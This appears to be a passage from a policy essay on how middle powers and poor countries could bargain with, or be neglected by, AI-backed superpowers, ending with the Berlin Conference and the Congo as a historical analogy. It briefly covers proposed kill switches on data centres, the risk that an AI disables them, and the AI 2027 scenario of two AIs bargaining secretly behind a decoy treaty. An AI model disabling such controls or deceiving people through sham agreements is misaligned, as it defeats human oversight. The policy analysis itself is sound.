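Amadori and colleagues consider whether a middle power with a nuclear arsenal could use it to stop a superpower's AI programme. They call such deterrence "exceedingly shaky", because the red lines would be hazy and the punishment could not be gradual. Suppose France threatened a nuclear strike if an American company trained an AI beyond some level. French officials would first have to find out that the company had crossed the line. They would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war that would destroy France, and the Americans would probably expect them to do nothing.

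A threat to fire on an invader is much easier to believe than a threat to fire over a share of new gains. An arsenal therefore mainly protects a country's disagreement point, which is what it is left with if there is no deal. It may keep the country independent, but it gives AI-backed powers little reason to offer a share of anything new. Forethought wants middle powers to keep weapons that could survive a first strike, as leverage and not for use.

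It is uncertain whether nuclear weapons would still deter the owner of a superintelligent AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, includes the argument that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. An OpenAI paper on international security is less reassuring. It considers what would happen to missile submarines, which deter only because they are hard to find, if a century of military science arrived every decade. Britain and France each have four and usually keep one at sea, so an enemy much better at finding submarines might need to find only one.

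### Turning to the rival power

An outsider that can supply either of two powers can ask each for a better offer. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India do this in AI governance. They delay commitments, align with different powers on different issues, and mediate between competing sets of rules. If a power loses what such a country supplies, its rival gains it. But this works only while both powers want the country's help and have something comparable to offer. It stops working if one power falls far behind or the two agree not to bid against each other.

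All three countries moved towards the United States on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The other signatories were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow a week later. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, the signatories promise stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of AI technology that could give someone a military or intelligence advantage.

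Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that the declaration creates five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led grouping of 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the grouping non-binding and centred on the United States. So the signatories could still sell to China, but threatening to do so would be more awkward after promising to guard the technology together. Press reports mention no guarantee of American frontier AI in return.

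Washington is also making it harder for other countries to deal with both the United States and China. It was preparing to tell dozens of countries to choose a side, and to drop from the American-led coalition any that joined China's AI framework, according to Mediafax's *Trump*, a Romanian article that relays a Reuters interview with a US official. The Vanguard USA reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

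### What middle powers could do with their leverage

Amadori and colleagues think that middle powers, which mostly can neither compete in the AI race nor stop it, may resort to the *Vassal's Wager*, their term for allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. Their model assumes that governments fail to agree on limits and that AI takes over AI research, so the leader keeps pulling ahead. The wager succeeds only if the patron finishes first, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war with its rivals and, once it has won, leaves the ally alone. If, for illustration, each of these had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the wager would succeed about 24 percent of the time. An ally whose patron won and then mistreated it would have "absolutely no recourse".

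This describes a race with one winner. In a multipolar scenario, the patron only has to survive as one of the powers, which is easier than winning the race. But it will also be bargaining with its rivals, and it might concede influence over an ally for something it wants more.

Leicht sees more danger in middle powers trying to manage without American AI. He counts 193 countries with no frontier AI developer, and he doesn't expect those with advanced economies to become destitute. They could protect their markets, keep making goods of 2026 quality and sell some luxuries and holidays to foreigners. Their economies might keep growing, but they would fall so far behind that the leading countries no longer needed anything from them. He calls this the *permanent periphery*.

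In Leicht's account, protection starts with rules that favour local AI. Firms that must use worse AI can't compete abroad, so the government protects them too, and then their suppliers. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered young industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the outside world. A sheltered Europe would be growing more slowly, and each year would make its return more painful. Leicht therefore wants middle powers to secure frontier AI, use it widely and make it easier for workers to change jobs. He also wants them to specialise in what AI developers will still need, such as German, Italian and Japanese manufacturing skill or Indian drug production.

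Amadori and colleagues could reply that a country that follows this advice has made the Vassal's Wager. Leicht partly concedes the point, since he lists entrenched dependence and geopolitical submission among the drawbacks and admits that no bottleneck lasts. He hopes the country will gain resources to invest in whatever comes next. Clingendael, a Dutch institute, has written a scenario in which countries trade away their sovereignty for access and the members of the European Union become "digital colonies".

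Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* warns that a country that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, worse terms and selective cut-offs, while one that limits its use of them may fall behind economically and militarily. The *Blueprint* proposes that mid-sized economies combine their resources. If they succeeded, they would no longer be outsiders. Leicht has estimated that a competitive model built by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. The countries could afford that, but he doubts their treasuries would pay, and the United States could withhold the chips.

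Forethought also thinks that middle powers would struggle to catch up. It shares Leicht's aim of securing access but wants middle powers to back their request with a threat. They would keep sending the United States chips and supporting it abroad. In return, they would demand access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would turn to China and sell it the chips and chip-making equipment instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments currently discuss. Taiwan in particular could hardly make the threat believable, since China claims its territory.

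Even if the United States agreed, it might break the deal once it had a superintelligent AI and no longer needed help. As security, Forethought suggests kill switches on American data centres, which would let the allies destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. Another version would put the centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

Allies could use a kill switch on one data centre at a time, so unlike a nuclear weapon, it would let them punish a small breach with a small penalty. They would still have to decide what counts as a breach, and the two months in which only American firms had Claude Mythos would have been a difficult case. The United States would have to let foreigners hold the means to wreck some of its most valuable property, and a spy who stole the codes could wreck it too. The United States might also secretly build a data centre without a switch. The allies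 would need the switches in place before the AI could disable them, but Washington would probably see no need to agree that early. Forethought's fallback is AI designed to refuse to attack other nations, which would protect middle powers even after they had lost their leverage.

Amadori's group would prefer that nobody built a superintelligent AI, and has designed a treaty that middle powers could use to try to prevent it. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict AI services from those countries. A country that continued dangerous research would face sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would fix the red lines and penalties in advance so that members acted together. It would take effect once the signatories had at least 20 percent of the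 world's output and 20 percent of its population.

The population requirement is the harder one for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain and Japan together have roughly a quarter of world output but only about 8 percent of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other populous countries. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain have all signed the San Francisco Declaration but did not join September's much milder "Call for Control". Each would be tempted to leave the others and negotiate its own access.

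According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues more generally that middle-power regulation to restrain frontier AI never had more than a marginal effect and is now counterproductive. Forethought expects the United States to refuse even a pause if it thinks the risk of losing control of its AI is low. Amadori's group accepts that isolation may fail to deter a superpower that believes superintelligence is close, so it wants the coalition to form early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the United States and China lead the coalition instead. Nobody would then need to coerce the two powers, but outsiders would have to wait for them to act.

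Middle powers can't follow all of this advice, because the plans use the same assets in incompatible ways. Selling chips to the United States in return for access speeds up the race that the coalition wants to stop, but a country that stops selling chips loses its best way to get access. The access plan looks more achievable, because AI companies want customers and sites, and the United Arab Emirates already has such a deal. But if Amadori and colleagues are right about where the race leads, the plan may give middle powers only a few comfortable years.

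### Whether ordinary trade would make outsiders rich

Outsiders might do well through ordinary trade, without any special bargain. Forethought gives reasons to hope so. An AI can't create much economic value by itself. It needs *complementary inputs* such as factories, skilled people, supplier relationships and trusted brands, and the owners of these might keep most of the gain. Inventors of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the benefits, and competition between AI companies would push prices down. Most of the complementary inputs are also outside the United States, so much of the gain would arise abroad.

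A drug factory in India might earn an extra $100 million a year by using a new process designed by AI. Supplying the design costs the AI company $5 million. If two companies offer equally good designs, competition pushes the price towards $5 million and the factory keeps most of the gain. If only one company can supply the design, or the two agree not to compete, the price could rise to nearly $100 million. If robots can also quickly build more factories just as good, the factory is no longer scarce, the price of the drug falls, and most of the benefit goes to patients, including poor ones if they can pay the lower price.

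In "Capital in the 22nd Century", Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue instead that the owners of capital would capture the gain. One reason to expect this is that most people live on wages from their work, which is itself a complementary input. If robots could do that work, the income would go to whoever owned the robots, the land and anything else still scarce.

The two views overlap, since factories are a form of capital. They differ over whether human skill and relationships would stay scarce. Forethought may well be right that they would for some years, while AI can design things faster than anyone can build them. The capital-owners' view becomes more plausible once robots can build and run factories.

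Forethought's second reason depends on where the inputs are, but the income from them goes to their owners. If American investors own the Indian factory, its profit counts as Indian output but belongs to the Americans. The Indian government could tax it, as long as the investors found it costly to leave and the US government didn't object. A country whose government or citizens own shares around the world, as Norway's government does, would be much safer than one that has only its people's labour to sell.

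Even a large gain in wealth could leave outsiders with almost no power. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. If its share rose to Forethought's figure of 99 percent while output everywhere else doubled, the American economy would be nearly 600 times its present size. People elsewhere would be twice as rich on average, and many would consider that a very good result.

But their governments would be bidding for energy, metals and chips against a buyer with 99 times their combined income. They couldn't keep up in weapons either. Leicht compares them to an eighteenth-century country that kept improving its sailing ships until it met steel-hulled steamships. Despite this relative decline, citizens of a doubled economy could live well if the stronger power left them alone, and Forethought regards that as an acceptable outcome. If that power were hostile, though, their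 new wealth would mainly be more for it to seize.

### Countries with none of these assets

Most low-income countries have little of what the powers want. Leicht says only that their task is harder in many ways and that they usually have no vital assets to misuse. None of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration is in Africa or Latin America.

Some poor countries do have minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which is probably the closest real case to C's mineral. But manufacturers already sell batteries without cobalt, and a superintelligent AI would presumably find more substitutes. Congo's army has also lost mineral-rich land in the east to rebels, so it could hardly keep out an AI-backed power.

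Poor countries have mostly sold cheap labour to the rest of the world. Clothing makes up more than four-fifths of Bangladesh's exports. Leicht expects AI to push down the prices that every exporting manufacturer can charge, and robots that could sew would eliminate Bangladesh's advantage. Bangladeshis could then buy many things more cheaply, but millions of them would have lost their wages.

Outsiders could gain leverage from their numbers where the rules count people or governments. Poor countries have most of the votes at the UN, and the treaty from Amadori's group would give populous ones bargaining power, because rich members couldn't meet its population requirement without them. This leverage lasts only as long as the superpowers care what the UN or the treaty coalition does.

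A poor country can also harm its neighbours without meaning to. If its government collapses, refugees and epidemics may cross the border. That gives an AI-backed power a selfish reason to send vaccines and food, but it could tighten its border controls instead.

Low-income countries together produce less than 1 percent of the world's output, so a power whose economy had grown several hundredfold could multiply their incomes at negligible cost to itself. But a country like Malawi would have no way to make it do so.

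## Whether the powers would look after outsiders unasked

An AI-backed power might help Malawi without being forced to, just because it would like Malawians to be better off. If it were rich enough, it could pay for a great deal of help even if it cared only a little.

### How far slight concern could go

An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Hume observed in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his second *Enquiry* (1751), that one rich person's passing vanity often costs "more than bread to many families". Economists often model this with logarithms, which make every doubling of someone's resources equally valuable, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

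Suppose a power values the logarithm of its own resources plus 0.01 times the logarithm of the outsiders' resources, and the outsiders have only what it gives them. It would give away the share s that maximizes ln(1 − s) + 0.01 ln(s). That share is 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or just under 1 percent, however rich the power is. If the power owned the whole economy after thousandfold growth, it would give outsiders about ten times today's world output, or roughly $140,000 a year for each person now alive.

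The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, argues in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows enough, redistributing a tiny share of wealth would support people without capital. If it grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1 percent would keep them as well off as they are today. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. Alexander made the same point as a joke in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, writing that because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, the worst case for everyone else is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". He also warns that people whose jobs disappear early could have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

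The powers might give up even less by leaving outsiders alone. Forethought describes an optimistic case in which the United States gives up little by binding itself not to crush other countries, because ruling them isn't one of its important goals and it gains their cooperation in return.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay by the technology writer Eric Drexler, extends the argument to conflict. Suppose two powers each hold half of today's resources, and the total is about to grow a thousandfold. On a natural logarithmic scale, each would gain 6.9 from an equal split and 7.5 from taking 90 percent. If losing a war for the larger share would leave a power no richer than it is today, it should start one only if it is more than 92 percent sure of winning. War is usually a bad gamble here because the other side can fight back. Outsiders mostly can't, so Drexler's reasoning offers them much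 less protection than it offers rivals.

### When concern buys nothing

All of this depends on the logarithms. Suppose instead that a power values each extra unit of its own resources at 1, no matter how many it has, and each unit for outsiders at a fixed weight below 1, even 0.99. It then loses more value than it gains by giving a unit away, so it gives nothing at any level of wealth.

People's appetite for food and houses does level off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that this might not help outsiders, because once very rich people have all the ordinary comforts they want, they will spend most of their money on whatever they want without limit, such as simulations of themselves. Suppose the power with the logarithmic tastes also wants ever more computers, and assigns a value of 1 to each batch that costs as much as today's world output. It will give to outsiders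 until a further gift is worth no more to it than spending the same money on computers, which happens when its giving reaches 1 percent of *today's* world output. That is over a trillion dollars a year, several times what rich countries now spend on aid, but it stays the same whether the economy grows tenfold or a thousandfold.

A power could also care about wellbeing in general without caring much about the people who already exist. If it wanted as much happiness as possible, it might do better by creating billions of contented digital minds than by helping Malawians, who need land, food and hospitals.

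With several powers, each may leave the giving to the others. If tastes are again purely logarithmic and two equal powers split the thousandfold economy, each wants the outsiders to have 1 percent as much as it keeps for itself. Each keeps only about half the total, so both are satisfied once their combined gifts reach about five times today's world output. A single owner would have given ten times today's output, and ten equal powers would together give about one times. An agreement to give together would bring the total back to ten.

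Forethought argues that such agreements matter even more when people's tastes are linear. If 101 equal powers each give one unit, outsiders gain 101 units, so the deal is attractive to a power that values a unit for outsiders at just 0.01 of a unit for itself. With only two powers, each would have to value it at more than 0.5. Forethought therefore wants power spread widely, and because everyone would rather someone else gave, it wants governments to be able to tax people for causes they vote for.

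This makes an electorate very different from a dictator. If 100 million linear voters each gave outsiders a weight of 0.01, every dollar of tax per head would bring outsiders $100 million, which each voter would value at $1 million. They would vote to give away nearly everything. Real electorates don't do this, so their concern for foreigners must either be extremely weak or level off as they give. The second seems much more likely, which is some evidence for the logarithmic picture. Forethought notes that people today behave roughly as if they spent a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, whatever its price. If so, making generosity cheaper wouldn't increase what they spend on it.

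Forethought offers a more speculative reason for hope, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe may contain enormous numbers of agents who reason alike, so a ruler who chooses to fund something they all value gains evidence that the others are doing the same. Even a lone dictator with very faint concern for others might therefore give generously. But this argument depends on an unusual view of how to make decisions, and the ruler would be funding what distant agents all value, which may not include the welfare of outsiders on Earth.

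### How much concern would stop a harmful deal

Outsiders may need the powers to refrain from harming them more than they need gifts. A power that gives C's loss a weight w values the harmful deal X at 50 − 40w and the harmless deal Y at 48, so it chooses Y if w is above 0.05. If sparing C meant that each power gave up 20 instead of 2, Y would be worth only 30 to it, and w would have to exceed 0.5. Many people would give up $2 to save a stranger $40, but far fewer would give up $20.

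The threshold is what a power loses by sparing C divided by the loss C avoids. Growth doesn't lower it if both amounts grow in proportion. A power that could use the resources of space might lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth's farmland. It would find restraint much harder if the outsiders occupied the one site it needed to stay ahead of a rival.

C may not need both powers to care. Suppose A gives C's loss a weight of 0.1 and B gives it none. X then gives A a gain of 16 and B a gain of 20, for a product of 320, while Y still gives each of them 18, for a product of 324. Nash's rule selects the larger product, so they choose Y. A single power with modest concern can therefore protect outsiders from harms that the powers can avoid with little loss to themselves.

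A's concern for C also gives B something to threaten. Suppose A gives C's welfare a weight of 0.5, and B can reduce that welfare by 40 without losing anything itself. If talks fail and B carries out the threat, A is left with 30 − 20 = 10, counting its concern for C, and B with 30. Splitting the remaining 60 evenly gives A 40 and B 60, instead of 50 each without the threat. C escapes the harm, but A ends up with 10 less. A government that foresaw this might prefer an AI that appeared not to care about outsiders.

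### Justice towards people with nothing to offer

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the strong owe the weak justice or only kindness. Hume thought that justice exists because it is useful to people who must live together. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be bound "by the laws of humanity" to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only with our permission.

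That is very close to the position of outsiders facing superintelligent AI. In his next paragraph, Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority over the Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them, and that the Europeans threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". By his account, then, compassion failed to protect the weak, just as the law did. He was more hopeful about women, who in many countries had no property but could usually win over individual men and so break up the male "confederacy". Outsiders with relatives and friends inside a power might manage something similar.

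Hume also argued that people would have no use for justice amid limitless abundance. If someone takes a thing from me and I can reach for another just as good, property is pointless. The optimists' future sounds similar, except that the abundance around outsiders would belong to someone else, whereas in Hume's version everyone can take from it without asking. Hume also said the chief advantage of the poets' golden age was the absence of avarice, ambition and cruelty.

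David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known modern attempt to derive morality from bargaining among self-interested people. That morality doesn't cover those who can't contribute to the common gain, and Gauthier accepted that this excludes animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. But he also limited where the bargaining may start. His *proviso* forbids people to better their own position through dealings that worsen someone else's, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves, so they can't bargain from gains made by force or fraud. When a power threatens to wreck C's economy and so moves the split from 50–50 to 65–35, the proviso rules out the threat and restores 50–50.

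The proviso doesn't rule out every harm to outsiders. In Gauthier's example, people dump waste in a river and harm those living downstream. They would gain just as much if nobody lived downstream, so in his sense they aren't profiting at anyone's expense. They need to stop or pay only once they want to trade or cooperate with their neighbours. Deal X, which puts the powers' heavy industry upwind of C, looks like the same case. Gauthier's reason for respecting the proviso is also weak here. He argued that people coerced into an agreement won't keep it once they are free to break it, as freed slaves would stop serving their former masters. That matters to a master who needs willing workers, but a power with robots doesn't need them.

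Martha Nussbaum rejected this starting point in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), arguing that such theories confuse who designs a society's rules with whom the rules are for. Because they imagine the bargainers as roughly equal and each seeking advantage, they leave people with disabilities, people in poor countries and animals with no claims, or with claims that someone may consider later. Nussbaum held that human dignity entitles every person to a decent minimum of certain capabilities, such as health, education and political participation, regardless of what they contribute. If she is right, AI-backed powers would owe outsiders a good deal. She didn't expect self-interest to make anyone meet such obligations, and relied instead on compassion and on education that extends it to more people.

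Peter Vanderschraaf's article "Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable" (2011) argues that a society built on mutual advantage need not limit its benefits to contributors. When able people deal with one another repeatedly, they can follow a rule of cooperating only with those who also help the vulnerable. In the running example, A and B each gain 20 a year by cooperating. Suppose each also pays C 1 a year, and each will stop cooperating if the other stops paying. A would save 1 by stopping but lose 20, so it pays even if it doesn't care about C.

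But A and B could just as easily follow a rule of never paying C, and each would be 1 better off. They could also start out paying and then agree to stop, and nobody would be left to punish them. Vanderschraaf's argument is most convincing in a large society where anyone might fall ill and people can't easily renegotiate the rules. It is less convincing for two superintelligent AIs, which could renegotiate quickly.

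### What rich countries give now

Foreign aid is a rough measure of how much governments care about people who can't force them to help. The main donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their national income, down from 0.34 percent in 2024, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 percent, the largest drop on record. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) attributes three-quarters of the drop to the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9 percent. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the UN target of 0.7 percent of national income.

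The abundance argument is that even this would be plenty. If the powers' income grew to a thousand times today's world output and they gave away 0.26 percent of it, outsiders would receive 2.6 times today's world output. That would be around $37,000 a year for everyone now alive, which is about the average income in Spain.

Donors have given a smaller share of their income as aid as they have become richer. In the early 1960s the share was above half a percent. Since then, income per person in the United States has more than tripled, and the donors' share has roughly halved. The amount of aid has still grown, so donors' behaviour falls somewhere between giving a fixed share and giving a fixed sum. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that the share will fall to 0.21 percent by 2028, on a slightly different measure, and describes the cuts as policy choices.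 The OECD expects aid to be 9.9 percent lower by 2028, whereas it would be 4.4 percent higher if donors kept to their 2025 share.

Some aid isn't given out of goodwill. Donors spent 13 percent of their aid on refugees in their own countries. Counting money from EU institutions, they gave $44.9 billion to Ukraine and a total of $28.1 billion to all the least developed countries. Ukraine needs the money, but Europe also has an interest in stopping the Russian army. In Malawi, foreign sources pay for about 60 percent of health spending. The OECD expects direct health aid to the country from donor governments to fall by half between 2024 and 2026.

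The OECD lists pressure to spend more on defence among the reasons for the cuts. Military spending worldwide reached a record $2.9 trillion in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026). That is nearly seventeen times the donors' aid. If AI-backed powers fear one another, they may spend money on weapons instead of helping outsiders.

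The United States gives about a tenth of one percent of its income in foreign aid. Alexander's figure for redistribution by government, 25 percent, is more than 200 times that. Unlike Malawians, poor Americans can vote in American elections. The abundance argument is therefore much stronger for a power's own citizens than for foreigners, and it is also weaker for people inside a power who have no vote.

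COVID-19 vaccines tested goodwill under more pressure. By the end of 2021, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses that year but delivered less than half. Rich governments had bought up the early supply, some buying several times what their populations needed, and India stopped exports during its own severe outbreak. In November the head of the World Health Organization said that six times as many boosters were being given worldwide each day as primary doses in low-income countries.

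Vaccinating the world faster would have cost relatively little. In May 2021, IMF staff proposed a $50 billion plan to do it and estimated that it would return $9 trillion, much of it to rich countries. Watson and colleagues (2022, *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*) estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021.

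Covid vaccine doses were scarce in 2021, and rich countries gave them away freely once they had more than they could use. In 2022 some poor countries were receiving more than they could distribute. This supports the argument that the powers would share once they had plenty, but it also shows that outsiders can be harmed while they wait. Outsiders would be at most risk during the transition to a superintelligent economy, while the powers are still competing for chips, energy and security and none feels rich enough to be generous.

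### Why goodwill could fail amid plenty

A power may want to be above other people, and more wealth doesn't satisfy that wish. If the wish is only to be richer, it may not matter much, because a power that gave away 1 percent of its wealth would still be 99 times as rich as all the outsiders together. Drexler notes that very unequal wealth can coexist with high living standards for everyone, but he concedes that a desire for power over others is a harder problem. A ruler who wants obedience can feed people well and still refuse to let them govern themselves.

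A power may also care about outsiders but have firm ideas about what is good for them. For more than a century, Canada's government took Indigenous children from their families and sent them to boarding schools meant to replace their language and religion. Some of the people who ran the schools believed they were helping. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people's values will come together, acknowledges that people with very different worldviews now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but it expects only very limited agreement in future. Health and money are useful for almost any purpose, so people can value both for now while disagreeing about what to use them for. A power with no material worries left might turn to other goals, such as saving souls.

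Even if most powers are kind, competition may favour the ones that aren't. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes that AI does what its owners want, and asks whether owners with good values would still lose ground to others. They wouldn't under the strategy-stealing assumption, because they could gather resources as ruthlessly as their rivals and spend them on better things at the end.

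Carlsmith's main counterexample is a value system he calls *locust-like*, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust arriving in a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would be unwilling to do the same, and they couldn't negotiate a slower race because the locusts enjoy racing. Ordinary arms races are easier to slow by agreement, because both sides would rather spend less.

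Several of his less exotic examples bear on outsiders. A decent power may refuse to lie or steal even though its rivals do. It may stop to think about whether its strategy causes suffering. It may have fragile humans to protect, which gives its enemies an easy target. Regular giving also puts a power at a disadvantage. If two powers grow equally fast but one gives away 1 percent of its wealth every year, it has 82 percent as much as its rival after twenty years and 37 percent after a century. It could invest now and give later, but hungry outsiders can't wait a century. It would be better for the two powers to agree that both will give, which works unless the rival is something like a locust.

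How much this matters depends on whether a smaller power can defend itself. If defence is easier than attack, a kind power can fall behind and still keep what it has. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier in space at about 80 percent, while Carlsmith was struck by how confidently people say such things. Selection against kind powers might also take a very long time, which would make it a bigger threat to outsiders' descendants than to anyone now alive. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on competition, but those limits frighten him too, because whoever enforced them would need a great deal of control over everyone else.

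### Bargaining in front of an audience

Forethought has suggested that bargaining among many powers could lead to agreements that reflect their more ethical values, because parties arguing about how to divide space or whether to build a dangerous technology tend to justify themselves by norms that others can accept. Forethought lists this as one possible advantage and gives no evidence for it, but the mechanism is familiar, and the political theorist Jon Elster called it the civilising force of hypocrisy. A delegate who can't say in public "we want this because we are strong" has to find a principle, and may then have to abide by it when it favours someone else. Inoue, by contrast, expects competing powers to govern in their own interest.

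This could help outsiders considerably if the principle were something like equal shares per person. Outsiders would give up nothing, and the powers wouldn't have to be sincere. But it works only if the powers are speaking to listeners whose opinion matters to them, such as voters, allies or smaller states with something to offer. The two AIs in *AI 2027* have no such listeners in their secret talks, and they use generous language only in the decoy treaty.

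When more powers bargain, secrecy is harder and each power has more potential allies to court. But the powers may still break their public promises, as the colonial powers did after pledging at the Berlin conference of 1884–85 to care for Africans' welfare.

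## When powers divided the lands of peoples who were absent

### Berlin and the Congo

The colonial powers made that pledge at a meeting they had called to avoid fighting one another over Africa, or "to stay out of each other's hair", as the history magazine Origins puts it in *1885*. Delegates from twelve European states, the United States and the Ottoman Empire met in Berlin between 15 November 1884 and 26 February 1885, with the German chancellor, Bismarck, as host. No African took part. Even Zanzibar got no invitation, although all the important European states acknowledged its full sovereignty at the time, as Craven notes in *Between law and history* (2015).

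The delegates had to agree on rules for free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and Niger, and what a government must do before the others would accept a new claim on the African coast. The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* required a power that took a stretch of coast to notify the other signatories, so that they could press claims of their own, but not the people who lived there. The power also had to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and trade. Craven quotes an American delegate, John Kasson, who wanted to require the "voluntary consent of the natives whose country is taken possession of", unless the natives had provoked the aggression, but the Act contains no such rule. When British officials asked their own expert, Edward Hertslet, whether consent was needed, he replied that it "would not appear to be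 necessary on all occasions".

The signatories gave Africans Article 6, in which the powers that ruled or had influence in the region bound themselves "to watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material well-being and to help suppress slavery. The signatories made more detailed plans for shipping. An International Commission would run navigation on the Congo, with the power to administer dues, raise loans and call on the signatories' warships. It was also supposed to supervise the promises in Article 6, but only where no power ruled. Anyone its staff wronged could complain to his country's consul, but Congolese villagers had no consul. The powers never set the Commission up.

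Most of the Congo basin went to a private association controlled by Leopold II, king of the Belgians. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley, who worked for Leopold, claimed that more than 450 chiefs had freely given up their sovereignty in treaties with the association. The powers recognised the association in separate agreements, mostly during the conference. The German Federal Foreign Office, in *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, describes the result as recognition of the Congo as Leopold's private property.

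Leopold's government then claimed all the land it considered vacant, including the forests where people gathered wild rubber. When world demand for rubber rose in the 1890s, officials set quotas for the villages. Soldiers took hostages to force the men into the forest, and killed or mutilated people whose villages delivered too little. In 1903 the British consul Roger Casement travelled upriver for three months and telegraphed London that he had found "shocking misgovernment and wholesale oppression" (quoted in the catalogue entry for Casement's *The eyes of another race*). An independent commission upheld his report in 1905, according to the introduction to Casement and Engohahe's *Victims of Belgian Congo Atrocities*. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from about a million to ten million or more, because nobody had counted the population in 1885.

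The pledge in Article 6 had some value. The Congolese could never invoke it themselves, but campaigners cited it, and the British Foreign Office compiled a 265-page brief accusing Leopold of violating the "spirit of the Berlin Act". Britain also had its own reasons to complain, because Leopold had broken the Act's ban on monopolies, which cost British merchants money. Casement's journey came eighteen years after the pledge. Belgium took the colony over from its king five years after that, and paid him 50 million francs in gratitude.

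### How much the conference decided

Historians have argued for decades about what the delegates at Berlin did. They did not carve up Africa on a map, as many people believe. Sybil Crowe, who wrote one of the early histories, thought that others had grossly exaggerated the Act's legal importance. Its rules on new claims applied only to coasts, nearly all of which Europeans had already seized, and required little more than notice after the event. The legal scholar Antony Anghie holds that Berlin turned Africa into a "conceptual *terra nullius*", land that legally belongs to nobody, and so silenced African claims to sovereignty.

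Craven thinks the choice between these readings is largely false. The Act did not partition any territory, but calling the conference set off a rush to claim it, because governments wanted stronger claims to bargain with. Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon in July 1884. While the delegates met, a British company's agent was still collecting treaties in northern Nigeria. If AI-backed powers announced talks on dividing the resources of space, they might set off a similar rush.

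Most of the borders came later, and Africans influenced them. *African Borders*, by Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, examines all 107 borders between African countries. Half did not exist in any form until 1891, and half changed in major ways after 1908. Europeans commonly accepted that a power with a recognised treaty from an African ruler gained everything that ruler governed. So they had to find out who governed what, and both European agents and African rulers had a reason to exaggerate how much a ruler governed. In 1890 Britain and France drew an arbitrary straight line through what is now north-western Nigeria. They redrew it in 1898 and again in 1904, and the positions of the Yoruba states and the Sokoto Caliphate influenced the result. Europeans took account of African or other non-European states, earlier white settlements or nomads' migration zones for 62 percent of Africa's borders.

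An African ruler's signature was therefore rather like C's mineral in the worked example. It had value because two rivals wanted it and had agreed to respect it. Rulers usually received little for it, since few could know what the Europeans would do with the document. The signature also affected only where the border ran, and Europeans ruled on both sides of it.

Where a border did cut through a people's homeland, the harm seems to have lasted. In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016) compared homelands split by a national border with homelands inside one country. Political violence was more common, more severe and longer-lasting in the split homelands, and neighbouring countries often sent in troops. Governments often discriminated against split groups, which fed ethnic wars, and those wars brought more discrimination. People who identified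 with a split group were also worse off economically. An earlier version of the paper (2011) found that they had less access to public services and worse schooling.

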